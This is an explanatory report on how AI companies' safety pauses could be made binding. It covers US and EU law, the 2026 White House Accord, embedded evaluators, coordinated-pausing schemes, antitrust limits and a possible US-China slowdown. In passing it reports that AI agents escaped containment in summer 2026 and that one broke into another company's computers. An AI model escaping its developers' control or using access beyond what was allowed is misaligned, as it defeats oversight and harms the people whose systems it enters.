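The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC worked together. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix it. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the chairman and president left within months. INPO's criticism carried great weight only after the NRC had shut down the reactors.

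INPO also had the advantage that most electricity companies in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so one that shut a reactor or shared its mistakes didn't lose customers to another. The companies feared that a second serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. AI companies may share some of that fear since the escapes of summer 2026, but they compete for the same customers.

### Who could order an AI company to stop?

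| Instrument | Who can order a halt? | On what evidence? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | No one | – | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No one | – | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement since August 2026 | European Commission, for sales in the EU | A breach of the law, or serious and substantiated concern about a large-scale risk | 3% of annual worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |
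| White House Accord, September 2026 | No one | – | None stated |

SB 53 applies mainly to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies of this size. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every 11 minutes.

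New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours and will be overseen by a new state office.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can evaluate a model, ask the company to reduce a risk, and require it to restrict sales or withdraw the model from the EU market. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to about 11 days of its worldwide revenue. For OpenAI, the maximum would be about $800 million at its mid-2026 revenue, more than three times the estimated quarterly cost of releasing Astra three weeks late. A fine near the maximum could therefore make a short pause cheaper than refusing.

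American officials can also act under powers unrelated to AI safety laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security but did not define its concerns. Such an order can take effect quickly, but if officials don't explain the danger, neither the company nor the public can tell what would have to change before officials lift it.

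### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page agreement. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four requirements. Each company must monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight.

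None of these requirements obliges a company to stop if the auditor finds a serious problem. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

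In December the companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee. But the commitments are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still have no completed audit a year later.

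Opinions of the Accord differ mostly over whether self-regulation is a good idea. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards an industry standard but thinks it leaves questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. The record of Responsible Care supports Wheeler. The Accord improves on that programme by calling for outside auditors, but it lacks the grades, insurance premiums and regulator that gave INPO its influence.

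### May a company weaken its own framework?

Laws, outside evaluators or agreements between rivals can generally make a pause binding. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, so ignoring a promise in it could now lead to a fine. But the company may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require a framework to include a promise to pause.

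Companies can also leave promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped the policy's general promise to pause, and the law did not prevent it from doing so.

A promise backed by law can still be too vague to enforce, and the company that wrote it can explain afterwards what it meant. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

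The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers to the public, and a company can't remove that duty by rewriting its own policy. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the easiest way for a company to show compliance. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send the European Commission any change to their safety framework within five business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

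The AI Act also contains the provision in current law that comes closest to making a pause pledge binding. If the Commission raises a serious risk with a company and the company offers steps to address it, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. For example, a company might offer to withhold a model until it had fixed a particular fault. Once the Commission had made the offer binding, the company would risk a fine if it released the model before fixing the fault.

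### Europe's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's powers may soon be tested. Euronews reported that by mid-October 2026 it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, because agents had escaped that summer. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

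The companies may have a serious defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents. But the code of practice that both companies signed covers development as well as sale, and an experiment is no longer private once an agent breaks into another company's computers.

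If the exemption applies, the Commission could order OpenAI to withdraw a model from European customers but couldn't order it to stop training its next model, even if that model was misbehaving. Most of the pauses in 2026 were in training and testing, which European regulators would then have no power to stop.

### Evaluators inside the building

Regulators can't act on a danger they don't know about, and companies train AI models out of regulators' sight. Embedded evaluators are meant to help regulators learn of such dangers. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access to its models and training processes, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings.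 Within a day, OpenAI promised to match the arrangement.

The two companies have since set different terms. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access close to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Neither company lets its evaluators stop a training run or a release.

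Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those examiners are effective because the law puts them there and the government can punish the bank. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Karpf also worries that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn will be tempted to apply for jobs at the company, and that evaluators whom the company pays well may become too close to it. He draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts while Enron was paying it large fees.

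The comparison with Andersen is a little harsh on METR, which has traditionally relied on donations rather than fees from AI companies. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, using private figures to calculate how close the company was to its threshold for automating AI research. Outsiders could not have made that calculation.

But METR's calculation did not lead to a halt, and Anthropic had no obligation to respond to it. Evaluators would have influence closer to that of a drug trial's monitoring committee if a regulator had to consider their warnings and could act on them. Without one, they can embarrass a company into pausing, but this will work best on companies that care about their reputation for safety.

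### A plan for pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI designed a scheme that would make one company's bad test result bind its rivals too. Their paper *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
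4. The developers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes companies pause. The loosest relies on public pressure. In a stronger version, the developers sign an agreement. In another, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails. In the strictest, the law requires them to pause.

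The scheme would remove much of the commercial penalty for stopping. But it might encourage companies to search less thoroughly for dangers, since a failed test would halt their own work and anger the rest of the industry. A company that had fallen behind would have an incentive to report an alarming result to hold up the leaders. A shared auditor would reduce both problems, because the companies wouldn't run the decisive tests themselves.

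The voluntary joint pause that Altman suggested in September resembles the looser versions, though Siddiqui reports that he admitted some rivals might refuse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also supported voluntary pauses until the industry agrees on common safety benchmarks.

### Would competition law allow it?

An agreement between rivals to slow down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits, and assess most others by weighing their effects on competition. An agreement between direct competitors not to improve their products too quickly is risky under either approach.

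A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended on the grounds that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court held that a group can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies have also abused such cooperation. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case without a trial.

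On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow down. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the alleged agreement could harm paying subscribers. They want triple damages and an order ending it.

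*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs built their case from public statements, without any leaked emails. Amodei had written that some safety talks between rivals would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present these statements as an offer, an acceptance and evidence that everyone knew the legal risk. But companies can support the same idea in public without agreeing to act on it, and can discuss safety methods without agreeing to delay a product. The lawsuit may therefore fail, but it may still make the companies' lawyers nervous about any talks on timing.

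Congress could create an exemption. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that a bill Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would let AI companies share information about threats. That is much narrower than permission to pause together. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

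Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the government to explain what current law allows. The Justice Department can do this for a particular plan by issuing a "business review letter" saying whether it expects to challenge the plan. Such a letter would not stop a private lawsuit like the one in September. Companies would also need to consider Europe. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

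A government order would avoid most of these difficulties, because companies don't have to agree on anything if a law requires each of them to stop under the same conditions. Competition law therefore allows AI companies to pause separately and governments to make them pause, but it hinders the voluntary joint pause that several of the companies' leaders say they want.

### What Amodei wants the law to say

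Amodei's proposals have become stricter over the year. In June 2026 he called for compulsory outside testing for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he also wanted a government agency like the FAA to be able to block or withdraw dangerous models.

In November he extended the idea to training. The principles quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* would let the government block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and an agency could lengthen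 the wait. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that followed the rules could still be sued for harm it caused.

Giving someone outside the company the power to order it to stop would fill the largest gap in American law, but it wouldn't guarantee that they used the power in time. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, but did so only after the second.

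Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, supports the power to block models but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgements, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. His group would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can count chips without first settling whether a model is dangerous, but the limit would slow safe research along with dangerous research.

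Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them if they become inconvenient, and that an industry should not design its own regulation. Mills cites critics who say that strict rules could also protect Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller competitors.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published his November proposals and announced the delay to the company's next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it fits Karpf's suspicion that the plan would cost Anthropic little.

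The conflict of interest is a good reason for legislators to get advice from people who don't work for AI companies. It is a weaker reason to reject the proposals, since a power to block training would apply to Anthropic as well. Karpf's argument is strongest against the voluntary measures, which Anthropic designs, carries out and can cancel. For example, Anthropic applied a 14-day wait to itself while recommending that the law require at least 60 days.

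### How much time would an American slowdown buy?

Lifland's group has estimated how long these measures would delay two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all office work. Each figure is the middle of a wide range and depends on the group's own model of AI progress.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
|---|---|---|
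| 60–90 day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's researchers keep working during the delay and can use what they learn when training begins.

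Whether a few months would be enough depends on how long it takes to learn to build such systems safely. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks it will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States can't slow down enough by itself without being overtaken. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

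Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian governments to build the most powerful AI first. He supports negotiating with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei believes the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions now. The two men therefore agree that an American slowdown is worthwhile and that a deal with China would be better, but they disagree about whether the slowdown could be enough without the deal.

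So far the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but they have not agreed to limit AI development. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company loosely modelled it on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Under the main treaty, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

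AI would be harder to inspect, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. Inspectors would probably need access to the chips or to records of how the chips had been used, and both governments would be reluctant to give a rival either. The missile treaty also shows why inspections would have to continue. Its inspections ended in 2001, and by the American account Russia began testing a banned missile later that decade. The United States left the treaty in 2019.
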